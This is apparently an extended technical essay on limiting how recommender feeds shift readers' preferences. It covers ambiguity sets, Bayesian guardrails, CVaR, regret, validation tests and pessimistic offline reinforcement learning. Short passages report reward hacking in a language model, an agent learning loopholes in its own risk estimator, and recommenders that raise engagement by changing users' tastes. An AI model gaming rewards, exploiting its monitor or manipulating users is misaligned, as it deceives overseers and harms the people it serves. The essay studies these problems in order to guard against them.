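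The radius can vary with observation counts alone, without a network. Suppose the app has 10,000 observations of each state and feed for established readers and 100 for new readers. The radii are then 0.037 and 0.37, so with $m_1$ as the estimate, B scores 1.3 for established readers and 0.1 for new readers. The app would serve B to established readers and W to new readers, whereas a single cautious radius would give everyone W.

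A trained radius is riskier for an app because the app could train it only on clicks. A feed that narrows a reader's tastes also makes her clicks easier to predict, so the network would shrink the radius for the readers the feed had changed most.

### Dropping implausible models

Designers could also drop every model whose probability falls below a threshold. In the feed example, a threshold of 0.1 removes $m_3$ and B wins again. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a version of this rule with a guarantee attached. They consider a system that must reject dangerous actions without knowing which of many theories of the world is true. It starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates these to posterior probabilities $w(i)$ as data arrive. With the theories in order from most to least probable, $i_1,i_2,\dots$, the plausible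 set is

$$\mathcal I^{\alpha}=\Big\{i_n:\ w(i_n)\ge\alpha\sum_{k\le n}w(i_k)\Big\}.$$

The set includes a model if the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of itself and all more probable models is at least $\alpha$. This ratio is 1 for $m_1$, $0.35/0.95\approx0.37$ for $m_2$ and 0.05 for $m_3$. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a wider set.

Let $i^*$ be the true theory, $w_0(i^*)$ its prior probability, and $H$ the event of harm from an action $x$. If $\alpha<\delta\,w_0(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action,

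$$P(H\mid x,i^*)\le\max_{i\in\mathcal I^{\alpha}}P(H\mid x,i).$$

The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises in expectation. The chance that the posterior ever drops below $\delta$ times the prior is therefore at most $\delta$. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is larger than $\alpha$, which is enough to keep the true theory in the set because the sum in the definition can't exceed 1. The argument allows the data to come from a policy that changes over time, as a platform's logs do, and it also covers the coupled shift.

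Under the guarantee, dropping $m_3$ limits the confidence the designers can claim that the set contains the true model. If the three models started with equal priors of one third, removing $m_3$ requires an $\alpha$ above 0.05, so $\delta$ must exceed 0.15 and the designers can claim at most 85 percent confidence. Claiming 95 percent requires an $\alpha$ below 0.017, which keeps $m_3$ in the set and W on the front page.

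Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden vector of ten yes-or-no values determines which features add to the payout. The agent starts with equal belief in all 1,024 possible vectors and learns from its payouts. A game lasts up to 25 rounds, but ends early if a payout above a threshold makes the machine explode. Before each round, a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeds a limit, and the game also ends if all ten arms are blocked. The team ran 10,000 games for each setting.

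With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. The agent rarely exploded when $\alpha$ was near 0, but it also earned little, even with a generous limit, because the guardrail blocked almost every arm. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over all the vectors. Each vector has a prior of one in 1,024, so a 95 percent guarantee would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The theorem therefore gives a strong guarantee only where the guardrail is close to blocking everything. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that demonstrations by a mentor might limit it.

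At larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated the danger far more often than the theorem requires, but the overestimates came from the safer arms. For arms whose true chance of explosion was 0.5, it usually underestimated the danger. Designers who test a set of preference-dynamics models should likewise count its misses separately for the most harmful feeds, because a good average over all feeds can hide them.

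The experiment also shows how small risks add up. With a limit of 0.1 per round, even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities let many games end in an explosion. If every round carried exactly that risk, 93 percent of games would end that way. Similarly, an app that accepted a 1 percent chance per day of permanently changing a reader's tastes would change the tastes of 26 percent of its readers in a month.

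Click data alone are a poor basis for weighting the models. If one model gives each click a probability 1 percent higher than another does, its likelihood is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 clicks. Real logs contain many more clicks, so almost all the weight would go to one model, even if every model is wrong and that one fits only slightly better. When the right model is missing, the posterior tends toward the model that predicts the data best, which may not be the most accurate about preference shifts.

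When the decision depends on one model, a small trial may be more useful than a better decision rule. Under $m_3$, feed B leaves 45 percent of readers preferring sensational news, compared with 12 percent under $m_1$. If $m_1$ is true, surveying 20 readers who have used B would typically reduce the odds on $m_3$ by a factor of about 160, provided the survey measures tastes reliably. If $m_3$ is true, the trial would leave about nine of the 20 readers preferring sensational news, instead of the two expected if they had used the unranked feed.

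### Averaging over the worst models

Instead of dropping $m_3$, designers can limit how much it counts. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. With $J_m(\pi)$ for the score of policy $\pi$ under model $m$, $p_m$ for the model's weight and $a$ for the fraction, it is

$$\min_{q}\ \sum_m q_m J_m(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_m\le \frac{p_m}{a},\quad \sum_m q_m=1.$$

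Gotoh and colleagues give the same formula for costs, with a maximum in place of the minimum. Under this formula, CVaR is also a worst case, taken over sets of weights in which no model's weight exceeds $1/a$ times its original share. When $a$ is 20 percent, the weight on $m_3$ can rise from 0.05 to 0.25, and B scores $0.25\times(-0.15)+0.75\times1.5=1.09$. At 10 percent, the weight can reach 0.5 and B scores 0.68. At 5 percent, the weight can reach 1, which gives the ordinary worst case.

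B beats W at any fraction above about 16.5 percent. Designers have to choose the fraction before they see that threshold, or they will be tempted to pick a feed first and then choose a fraction that justifies it. The weights matter just as much. At 20 percent, B wins only if $m_3$ has a weight below about 0.06. Designers who settled on 0.05 by discussion would struggle to defend it against 0.07, at which W would win.

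CVaR is easier to justify when the models describe types of reader whose shares the platform can estimate. In the earlier mix with 5 percent susceptible readers, averaging feed S's shift over the worst-affected 5 percent gives 0.30, the figure for the susceptible readers, instead of the overall 0.06. Choosing the fraction then means deciding how small a group to protect, a question people outside the company can also answer.

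### Regret against the best feed

The worst case can reject a feed because every feed looks bad under some model, including the feeds that would replace it. Regret corrects for this by comparing each policy with the best one available under the same model:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{m\in\mathcal U}\ \Big[\max_{\beta}J_m(\beta)-J_m(\pi)\Big].$$

| Regret | W | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
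| $m_2$ | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| $m_3$ | 0 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| Largest | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

Minimising the largest regret still doesn't select B, because B does far worse than W, the best feed, under $m_3$. This criterion ignores the models' weights, so an unlikely model counts as much as a likely one. Randomising lowers the largest regret from 0.75 to about 0.44, but the best mixture gives S to 18 percent of readers, W to 52 percent and B to 30 percent.

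When the shift is a difference between two numbers, as in this example, the reference policy's number appears in both scores and cancels out of the regret. This fixes the earlier problem that whichever of W and B served as the reference won under the wide set, but it also removes a protection. Adding the model $m_4$, in which the unranked feed bores readers so much that they leave for a sensational site, raises W's largest regret to 2.1, while B's stays at 1.15 and S's at 1.0. The rule then picks S, the most sensational feed, so designers who use regret should also set a limit on the shift.

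The evidence that regret is less cautious than the worst case comes from language models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the reward model as uncertain. For a fixed prompt, the plausible rewards lie within an L1 distance $\delta$ of the estimates $\hat r$. The worst-case regret of a policy that gives response $i$ probability $\pi_i$ is then

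$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

Suppose the estimated rewards of two responses differ by $d$. Minimising this expression puts all the probability on the response with the higher estimate while $\delta\le d$, and $\tfrac12+\tfrac{d}{2\delta}$ on it once $\delta>d$. For estimated rewards of 1.5 and 1.0 and $\delta=1$, that response gets 75 percent. Optimising the ordinary worst case instead gives an even split as soon as $\delta$ exceeds $d$, ignoring which response looked better. Minimising regret also approaches an even split as $\delta$ grows, so it only delays the problem of a set that is too wide.

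In the paper's experiments, the regret method reached a peak score of 1.43 on a held-out reward model that stood in for human judgement. GRPO and PPO, two standard training methods without any robustness correction, reached 1.27 and 1.20, and the ordinary worst-case method reached 0.79. However, the uncertainty in these experiments was about what people like, with the same error budget for every response. Preference dynamics have no such closed form. Designers with a list of models would have to train the best policy under each one before they could compute regret, and minimax-regret problems are often NP-hard even without changes over time.

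### Testing predictions of choices

Once the designers have a set and a rule, they can check how well each model predicts held-out choices. They can hold out a random sample of readers, but holding out a whole feed is a harder and more relevant test, because the penalty depends on predictions for feeds the logs rarely cover. A model that predicts clicks well on familiar feeds but badly on the held-out one is unreliable for evaluating a new policy.

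The choice model needs its own test because every estimate of preferences depends on it. Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave their network a wrong choice model, in which users' predictability varied across the circle of tastes in a different pattern from the true one.

The network's estimates of initial preferences seemed to degrade even less than the predictions of later preferences. The error on held-out choices grew as the choice model got worse, which is useful to a platform because it can measure that error.

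Designers can turn this into a calibration:

1. Simulate readers with a known choice model and known dynamics.
2. Train the user models with a choice model that is slightly wrong.
3. Record the error on held-out choices and the error in the estimated shift.
4. Make the choice model more wrong and repeat.

The results show how large an error in the shift usually accompanies a given rise in choice error. When designers compare candidate choice models on real logs, they can then use the gap in held-out error to judge roughly how far off the estimated shift may be.

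Carroll and colleagues' test was fairly easy. The wrong choice model had the right formula with the wrong parameter values, and the network described preferences as a mixture of bell curves around a circle, which suited the simulated users. They credit that representation with helping the network find the right preferences when other preferences would have explained the choices equally well. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate. Real readers skip slates, close the app or click the top item out of habit, so designers should also try choice models with the wrong formula.

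### Simulating readers from outside the set

A set of models will look good in any test that draws its simulated readers from that set, so a fairer test draws them from a model outside it. Carroll and colleagues ran such a test on a set of one when they compared estimated and true scores, because their learned model only approximated the simulated users. Each policy's shift from the natural course is its engagement minus its score under natural preferences.

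| Policy | True shift | Shift in the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the true users | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| No penalty, trained in the learned model | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalty, trained on the true users | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Penalty, trained in the learned model | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The learned model understated the large shifts and overstated the small ones. A limit of 2 or 3 would have sorted all four policies correctly. A limit of 4 would have passed the policy with the largest true shift, and a limit of 1.2 would have rejected both penalised policies although their true shifts were within it. The model's worst estimate was for the unpenalised policy trained on the true users. It also put that policy's engagement at 5.58 when the true figure was 7.49, although it had estimated engagement accurately for policies trained inside it. This weakens the earlier case for exempting engagement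 from the worst case, at least for policies whose clicks the platform hasn't yet observed.

Designers with several models can hold each one out in turn, treat it as the truth, and build the worst case from the others. They then count missed shifts, where a feed passes although it should lose to the reference, and wrong flags, where a feed fails although it should pass. In the feed example, B should fail if its shift exceeds 0.12, and S if its shift exceeds 0.20.

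| Held-out truth | Feed | True shift | Worst case, all other models | Result | Worst case, never using $m_3$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | B | 0.02 | 0.35 | wrong flag | 0 | correct |
| $m_1$ | S | 0.30 | 0.30 | correct | 0.05 | missed |
| $m_2$ | B | 0 | 0.35 | wrong flag | 0.02 | correct |
| $m_2$ | S | 0.05 | 0.30 | wrong flag | 0.30 | wrong flag |
| $m_3$ | B | 0.35 | 0.02 | missed | 0.02 | missed |
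| $m_3$ | S | 0.30 | 0.30 | correct | 0.30 | correct |

Leaving $m_3$ out of the set reduces the wrong flags from three to one and raises the missed shifts from one to two. This may still be the better choice, but it also means missing S when $m_1$ is true and absent from the set. With more models, the designers should rebuild the set from simulated logs each time, so that the test covers the whole procedure.

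The same test on the five psychological rules shows that an extreme model can compensate for a missing one. Under the mere-exposure rule, the reader who mildly disliked sensational news came to love it. If the designers had left that rule out, only the chosen-preferences rule would have predicted any movement toward sensational news. But they would be most likely to remove the chosen-preferences rule as unrealistic, because it changes tastes in a day. With both rules removed, the penalty for that reader would have been zero.

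Designers should run these tests on the finished policy, because training can push it toward situations where every model in the set understates the shift. Bengio and colleagues raise the same worry about an agent that learns the loopholes in its own risk estimator. If the set misses nothing in 20 trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Even that figure assumes the 20 held-out models are a random sample of possible readers, which they aren't, because the designers thought of all of them.

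### What the tests can't show

These tests all rely on clicks or on simulated readers whose preferences the designers invented. If two models predict the same clicks under every feed the platform has served, they have the same error on held-out choices.

Bengio and colleagues study two theories, one saying that harm has occurred and the other saying only that someone has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their probabilities. The same is true of Cohen and Hutter's worlds that differ only after some event, until that event happens. For a small enough $\alpha$, the plausible set keeps both theories. Likewise, for the reader whose clicks on sensational stories rose from 60 to 80 percent, the weights on changed tastes and on greater consistency are still the ones the designers started with.

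If the app has never served feed B, no observation supports or contradicts $m_3$'s prediction about it, so the weight of 0.05 on $m_3$ reflects only the designers' opinion. They can reasonably drop a model when a trial has produced evidence against it, but a low weight alone is a weak reason to drop a model that no data could have contradicted.

Carroll and colleagues argue that if a model predicts behaviour well, its estimates of preference shifts deserve some confidence. That seems right for choosing between models that agree on how tastes produce clicks. Detecting a mistake that all the models share requires outside evidence, such as a survey, and a survey helps only to the extent that readers can report how their own tastes have changed.

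## Comparison with pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past behaviour, without trying new actions. Its standard safeguard is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions with little data in the log. A worst-case preference-shift penalty also lowers a policy's score when a learned model might be wrong, but the two methods can rank the same feeds in opposite orders. A feed can be well documented in the log and still change people a great deal, so pessimism does not necessarily protect readers from manipulation.

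### Planning in a model learned from logs

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) names recommendation, online education and clinical trials as natural uses of offline learning. In all three, people are part of the environment. Their psychology is hard to simulate accurately, and a learner that experiments on them can do harm, whereas a platform can collect logs from its normal operation. However, the logs may be a poor guide to a new policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists limited coverage and a mismatch between the logged behaviour and the policy the learner is trying to find as two basic difficulties.

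A model-based learner fits a model of the transitions to logged data, then searches for the policy with the best return in that model. The search tends to find policies whose return the model overestimates. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots this way without any safeguard. Performance matched earlier offline methods at first, but on three of the four robots it could fall quickly after a few hundred more policy-improvement steps.

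The simplest pessimistic remedy is the lower-confidence-bound rule. For a single choice between actions with rewards from 0 to 1, the learner picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat r(a)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_a}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average logged reward, $n_a$ is the number of observations, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error for each action. Suppose readers clicked on one feed 50 percent of the time in 10,000 views and on another 60 percent of the time in 20 views. At $\delta=0.05$, the bounds are 0.49 and 0.30, so the learner picks the familiar feed. The other feed would win if it kept its 60 percent rate for about 145 views. In a problem with many steps, the learner subtracts a margin like this for every state and action as it computes their values.

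### MOPO and MOReL

Two groups working at the same time in 2020 built this idea into model-based learning. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the model's error in predicting what follows action $a$ in state $s$. To derive $\lambda$, they show that a policy's return in the model differs from its true return only through errors in the predicted next states. The effect of each error scales with how much the value of the next state can vary. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, every state's value lies between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $u$ measured in L1 distance, $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough that the penalised return never exceeds the true one.

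That value is very conservative. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, $\lambda$ is 9, so a possible error of 0.1 in the predicted distribution lowers the reward by 0.9 per step, almost the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues therefore tune $\lambda$ in practice. They also replace the error bound, which nobody can compute, with the largest standard deviation that any member of an ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee.

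The penalty still lets a policy leave the logged behaviour when the model seems reliable. In one test, the logs came from a simulated cheetah running, and the new task was to jump while running. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best logged run and 2,971 for the same method without the penalty. On a second task, in which a simulated ant had to run at an angle, MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best logged run and 14 without the penalty. MOPO did worse on logs from a single half-trained policy, where methods that stay close to the logged actions often beat it.

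MOReL uses a threshold instead of a graded penalty. It labels each state-action pair known or unknown, and sends the simulated agent from any unknown pair to an extra state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward forever. In practice, a pair is unknown if the predictions of any two ensemble members differ by more than a set amount. Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's graded penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Kidambi and colleagues nevertheless report average scores of 64 for MOReL and 37 for MOPO on 12 standard datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

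Both designs are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train controllers for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a simulated run when the model's predictions become unreliable, and proves that this amounts to planning in a MOReL-style model that gives zero reward after the stop.

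Designers should not copy that last device into a preference-shift penalty unchanged. If a simulated reader's tastes become unpredictable on day 3 of a 30-day run and the simulation stops there, the total includes three days of shift and omits the other 27. The feed would look safer because the model's predictions about it were less certain. To keep the estimate cautious, the simulation would have to count the largest possible shift for every remaining day.

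### What the data must cover

The main guarantee for MOPO compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with every other policy $\pi$. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the true return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ the total discounted error bound along the course that $\pi$ takes in the model. Then

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\big\{\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}.$$

The learned policy $\hat\pi$ is nearly as good as any policy $\pi$ that stays where the model is accurate. This holds because the true return of $\hat\pi$ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of $\pi$, since $\hat\pi$ maximises that quantity. The penalised return of $\pi$ is at most $2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ below its true return, because the penalty and the model's error each contribute at most $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$.

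This is a single-policy coverage guarantee, because the log has to cover only one good policy. A learner that trusted its model everywhere would need data on all policies, since one overrated policy is enough to mislead it. The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient,

$$C_\star=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^\star}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi^\star}$ is how often the best policy visits each state and action and $d^{D}$ is how often they appear in the log. If the best policy shows feed B every day and the log shows it on 2 percent of days in the same states, $C_\star$ is 50. A bound proportional to $C_\star$ would then require 50 times as much data as a log made by the best policy itself. According to Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, poor coverage can make a guarantee useless however simple the problem is. If $C_\star$ is infinite, reliable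 improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

Kidambi and colleagues give a version that depends on time. With enough data and computation, MOReL's shortfall from the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is the first time the best policy reaches an unknown state and action. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the shortfall is at most 0.85 if that happens on day 30, but could be 14.6, out of a possible 20, if it happens on day 3. They prove that in the worst case no offline method can do much better.

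### The penalty as a softened robust MDP

The robust MDPs described so far are strict, meaning they ignore models outside the ambiguity set. A soft robust MDP considers all models but adds to the return a term that grows with a model's distance from the nominal one, so a distant model is the worst case only if it lowers the return enough to outweigh that term. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes pessimistic methods in general as robust MDPs that differ in their ambiguity sets and in how strictly they apply them, and interprets a reward penalty of the form $r-\lambda u$ as a soft robust MDP.

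If $u(s,a)$ is the radius of an L1 ball around each predicted distribution, MOPO's derivation holds for every model in those balls, so the penalised return is also a lower bound on the worst-case return over them. MOPO then differs from the robust Bellman equation mainly in avoiding the search for the worst model, which gives a looser bound.

Soft robustness is also an option for the preference-shift penalty. With scores $J_m$ for each model, weights $p_m$ and a price $\tau$ on departures from those weights, the soft worst case is

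$$\min_q\Big[\sum_m q_mJ_m+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big]=-\tau\ln\sum_m p_m\,e^{-J_m/\tau}.$$

*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) proves that soft robust MDPs are equivalent to a form of risk-sensitive MDP, and offers an offline algorithm for the Kullback-Leibler case that may suit only small sets of actions. A list of three models needs no such algorithm. With weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 on $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, the soft score for feed B is 1.34 at $\tau=1$, 1.10 at $\tau=0.5$ and 0.59 at $\tau=0.25$, compared with −0.15 under the strict worst case. B scores higher than the unranked feed W whenever $\tau$ is above about 0.43. The soft score avoids a hard boundary for the set, but the designers still have to choose $\tau$ and defend the weight on $m_3$.

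### What pessimism protects

MOPO and MOReL both bound the return from below. For a news app the return is engagement, so a pessimistic learner can still gain by changing a reader's preferences. In the example of the partisan reader, mixed slates returned 5 in total, and one day of partisan slates was certain to convert her. If the plausible chance of conversion on each day of partisan slates instead runs from 10 to 60 percent, partisan slates return 5.84 in total at the bottom of that range and 8.06 at the top, both more than mixed slates return.

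A pessimistic learner uses the worst-case return of 5.84, which is still more than 5, so it tries to convert her. It would choose mixed slates only if the set included conversion chances below about 5.6 percent, and only because her conversion might then come too late to be worthwhile. The model in which the fewest readers convert gives the lowest return, even though it is the best case for the readers.

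The two methods also fall back on different policies. Where data are thin, a pessimistic learner stays near the logged behaviour, and MOPO's guarantee implies that it should do about as well as the logged policy. On a commercial platform, that policy is usually the engagement ranker. If the ranker already pushes readers toward sensational news, pessimism does not discourage the learner from doing the same. A preference-shift penalty instead falls back on its reference policy, even when that reference is users not having the app, which the logs do not cover.

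Offline learning also assumes that the log records the next state. In the theory Jiang and Xie set out, each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A robot's designers can check predicted joint angles against measured ones and adjust $u$ accordingly. The news app never measures users' tastes, so its error estimate can cover only its predictions of clicks.

Importance sampling, a method from the same field, avoids this difficulty. It reweights each logged history by how much more likely that history is under the new policy than under the logged one, and it doesn't use states. An app that randomised its feeds and surveyed readers' tastes at the end of a month could estimate the average shift under a new policy without a model of choices or preferences. But Jiang and Xie show that the data required can grow as $C_{\mathcal A}^{H}$, where $C_{\mathcal A}$ is the largest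 ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any one choice and $H$ is the number of choices. With three equally likely feeds and a fresh choice each day for 30 days, that factor is about 200 trillion. If the app instead assigns each reader one feed for the whole month, there is only one choice and the factor is 3.

### When the models agree about a harmful feed

Suppose the news app has two more feeds, C and D. Feed C opens every visit with the most alarming story of the day. It earns 2.2 in engagement, and both $m_1$ and $m_2$ predict that 60 percent of its readers will come to prefer sensational news. Feed D opens with a new crossword and earns 1.8. Both models predict that D affects readers' taste for news exactly as W does, but the chance that readers' next visit will be in the morning is 0.8 under $m_1$ and 0.2 under $m_2$.

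The disagreement penalty in the table is 5 times the largest gap between the two models' predictions. The worst-case penalty is 5 times the largest shift relative to W under either model.

| | W | B | S | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Chance of coming to prefer sensational news, $m_1$ | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Chance of coming to prefer sensational news, $m_2$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
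| Largest disagreement | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Score with disagreement penalty | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 2.20 | −1.20 |
| Worst-case shift | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Score with worst-case shift penalty | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.55 | 1.8 |

The disagreement penalty on C is zero, so C ranks first however heavily the designers weight disagreement, but it ranks last under the worst-case shift penalty. D ranks last under the disagreement penalty, because the models can't predict an unimportant habit, and first under the shift penalty.

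The models may agree about C because they all predict its effect accurately. Models agree most about the feeds that a platform has served most, so if C is the feed the app runs today, its effect on readers is among the best documented in the log. As the log grows, the disagreement penalty shrinks toward zero for every feed the log covers, and a pessimistic learner ends up maximising engagement. The shift penalty instead converges to C's actual influence on readers.

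The estimate that MOPO uses in practice gives a different answer because it measures the noise that each model predicts, not disagreement between models. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that Yu and colleagues tried only this predicted noise, and that later work introduced measures of disagreement. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.49 for C. With a weight of 5, C scores −0.25 and B wins with −0.02. But the penalty is highest when both outcomes are equally likely and falls as one becomes more certain. If C converted 95 percent of its readers, its penalty would drop from 2.45 to 1.09, and C would win with 1.11.

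D's good result depends on how the designers built the set. If the set were count-based and there were no data on D, the shift penalty would flag D just as pessimism does. D passes only because both models include the assumption that crosswords don't change people's taste in news.

The two safeguards can work together. Carroll and colleagues' learned model underestimated engagement for a policy trained outside it, and if it instead overestimated a policy's engagement, it could lead a planner to choose that policy. Designers could therefore subtract a disagreement penalty for predictions of engagement and a worst-case penalty for preference shifts. If the disagreement penalty also covered predictions of preferences, the two penalties would count the same uncertainty against S twice.

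### Does offline learning need pessimism?

Ni and colleagues tested a learner that maximises its average return over an ensemble of models, with no penalty for uncertainty. Its policy can depend on everything it has seen so far, so it can learn during deployment which model is right.

A slot machine with two arms illustrates the difference between a pessimistic learner and an averaging one. The log covers only the first arm, which pays out half the time. An ensemble trained on the log was about ten times as uncertain about the second arm, so a large enough penalty kept the pessimistic learner on the first arm whatever the second one paid. Over 100 pulls, the averaging learner briefly tried the second arm and then settled on the better one. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic learner when the second arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

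On 33 standard datasets, mostly of simulated robots, the full method roughly matched leading pessimistic algorithms and set new records on seven. It did best where the logged behaviour was poor, or where it was middling and the data had moderate coverage. Its simulated runs usually lasted 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short runs failed because they overestimated values. A long run replaces the learner's estimate of distant rewards with simulated rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate keeps 95 percent of its weight after 5 steps, 53 percent after 64 and less than 1 percent after 512. The method is still cautious in one respect, because it ends a run when the models' predictions differ too much.

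For influence penalties, the result is a reason to consider averaging over models instead of taking the worst case. In the feed example, an equal average over $m_1$ and $m_2$ gives B 1.55 and C −0.43, so C is ruled out under either method because both include a term for influence. The result also makes such a term more important, because a learner that plans well over hundreds of steps is better able to gain from changing its users, as Carroll and colleagues' unpenalised long-horizon recommender did.

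The inference has an important weakness. Trying the second arm takes a few pulls and leaves the slot machine unchanged, but a recommender that learns by trying feed C on real readers may permanently change their tastes before it learns anything. None of these benchmarks includes people or measures any harm other than lost reward.

### When conservatism may backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative offline training made later reward hacking worse. Reward hacking means raising a learned reward without improving what it was meant to measure. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model on pairs of better and worse answers, varying how strongly each was held close to a reference model. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward,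 and compared that score with the share of correct answers. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the learned reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy. It rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as conservatism increased.

The evidence is weak. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper gives no standard errors for the damage. The gap between learned reward and accuracy was negative for most of training, and the damage measure ignores those periods. The least conservative version reached values as low as −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting value close to zero.

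The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservatism narrows the range of the model's answers, which pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But that range was nearly identical at all three strengths of conservatism, and the most conservative version's answers were closest to the training data. A proof in the appendix also shows that the range widens with conservatism, which contradicts the paper's proposition.

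Even so, the experiment is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' earlier finding that further training can exploit errors shared by an ensemble. A platform might train a recommender cautiously on its logs, then let it keep learning from live clicks while an ensemble estimates its effect on users' tastes. Caution in the first stage is little evidence that the second is safe. Designers would need to check the updated policy against a measure it isn't training on, such as a survey. The experiment doesn't help decide how wide an ambiguity set should be, because keeping a policy near a reference model is a different kind of caution from taking the worst case over models of people.

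### Keeping several trade-offs

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes HiP3, a method that adjusts the strength of pessimism online instead of fixing it in advance. HiP3 trains a pool of policies offline, each with a different trade-off between the model's predicted return and its certainty. After deployment, a selection rule picks a policy from the pool for each state and is updated using the observed rewards.

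In a small experiment that motivated the design, the most pessimistic policy did best when the live task matched the logged one, and the most optimistic did best when the physics and reward changed. Across 12 sets of simulated-robot logs, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. The next-best method, which learned from scratch, averaged 71.9 and 59.4. Removing the pool and fine-tuning a single policy lowered the score on all 12 changed tasks. On four tasks, the pool scored 82.1, compared with 62.6 for a set of policies trained with five fixed weights on the two goals. A weighted sum can miss some of the best trade-offs when the curve of possible results isn't convex, and for the same reason, a penalty weight can't reproduce every limit on preference shift.

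Designers of a recommender could build a similar pool of policies with different trade-offs between engagement and worst-case preference shift. People outside the company could then choose among actual policies, which is easier than choosing a penalty weight.

The live half of HiP3 transfers badly to a news app. Its selection rule learns from observed reward, which for the app is clicks, so given a pool of W, B, S and C, it would learn to choose C. The app could feed surveyed tastes into the rule, but the rule updates at every step, and surveys arrive weeks after the slates that caused the change. HiP3's performance also still drops at the start of live training. This does no lasting harm in a simulator, where the robot returns to its initial position after each attempt, but readers would keep whatever tastes the attempt left them with.
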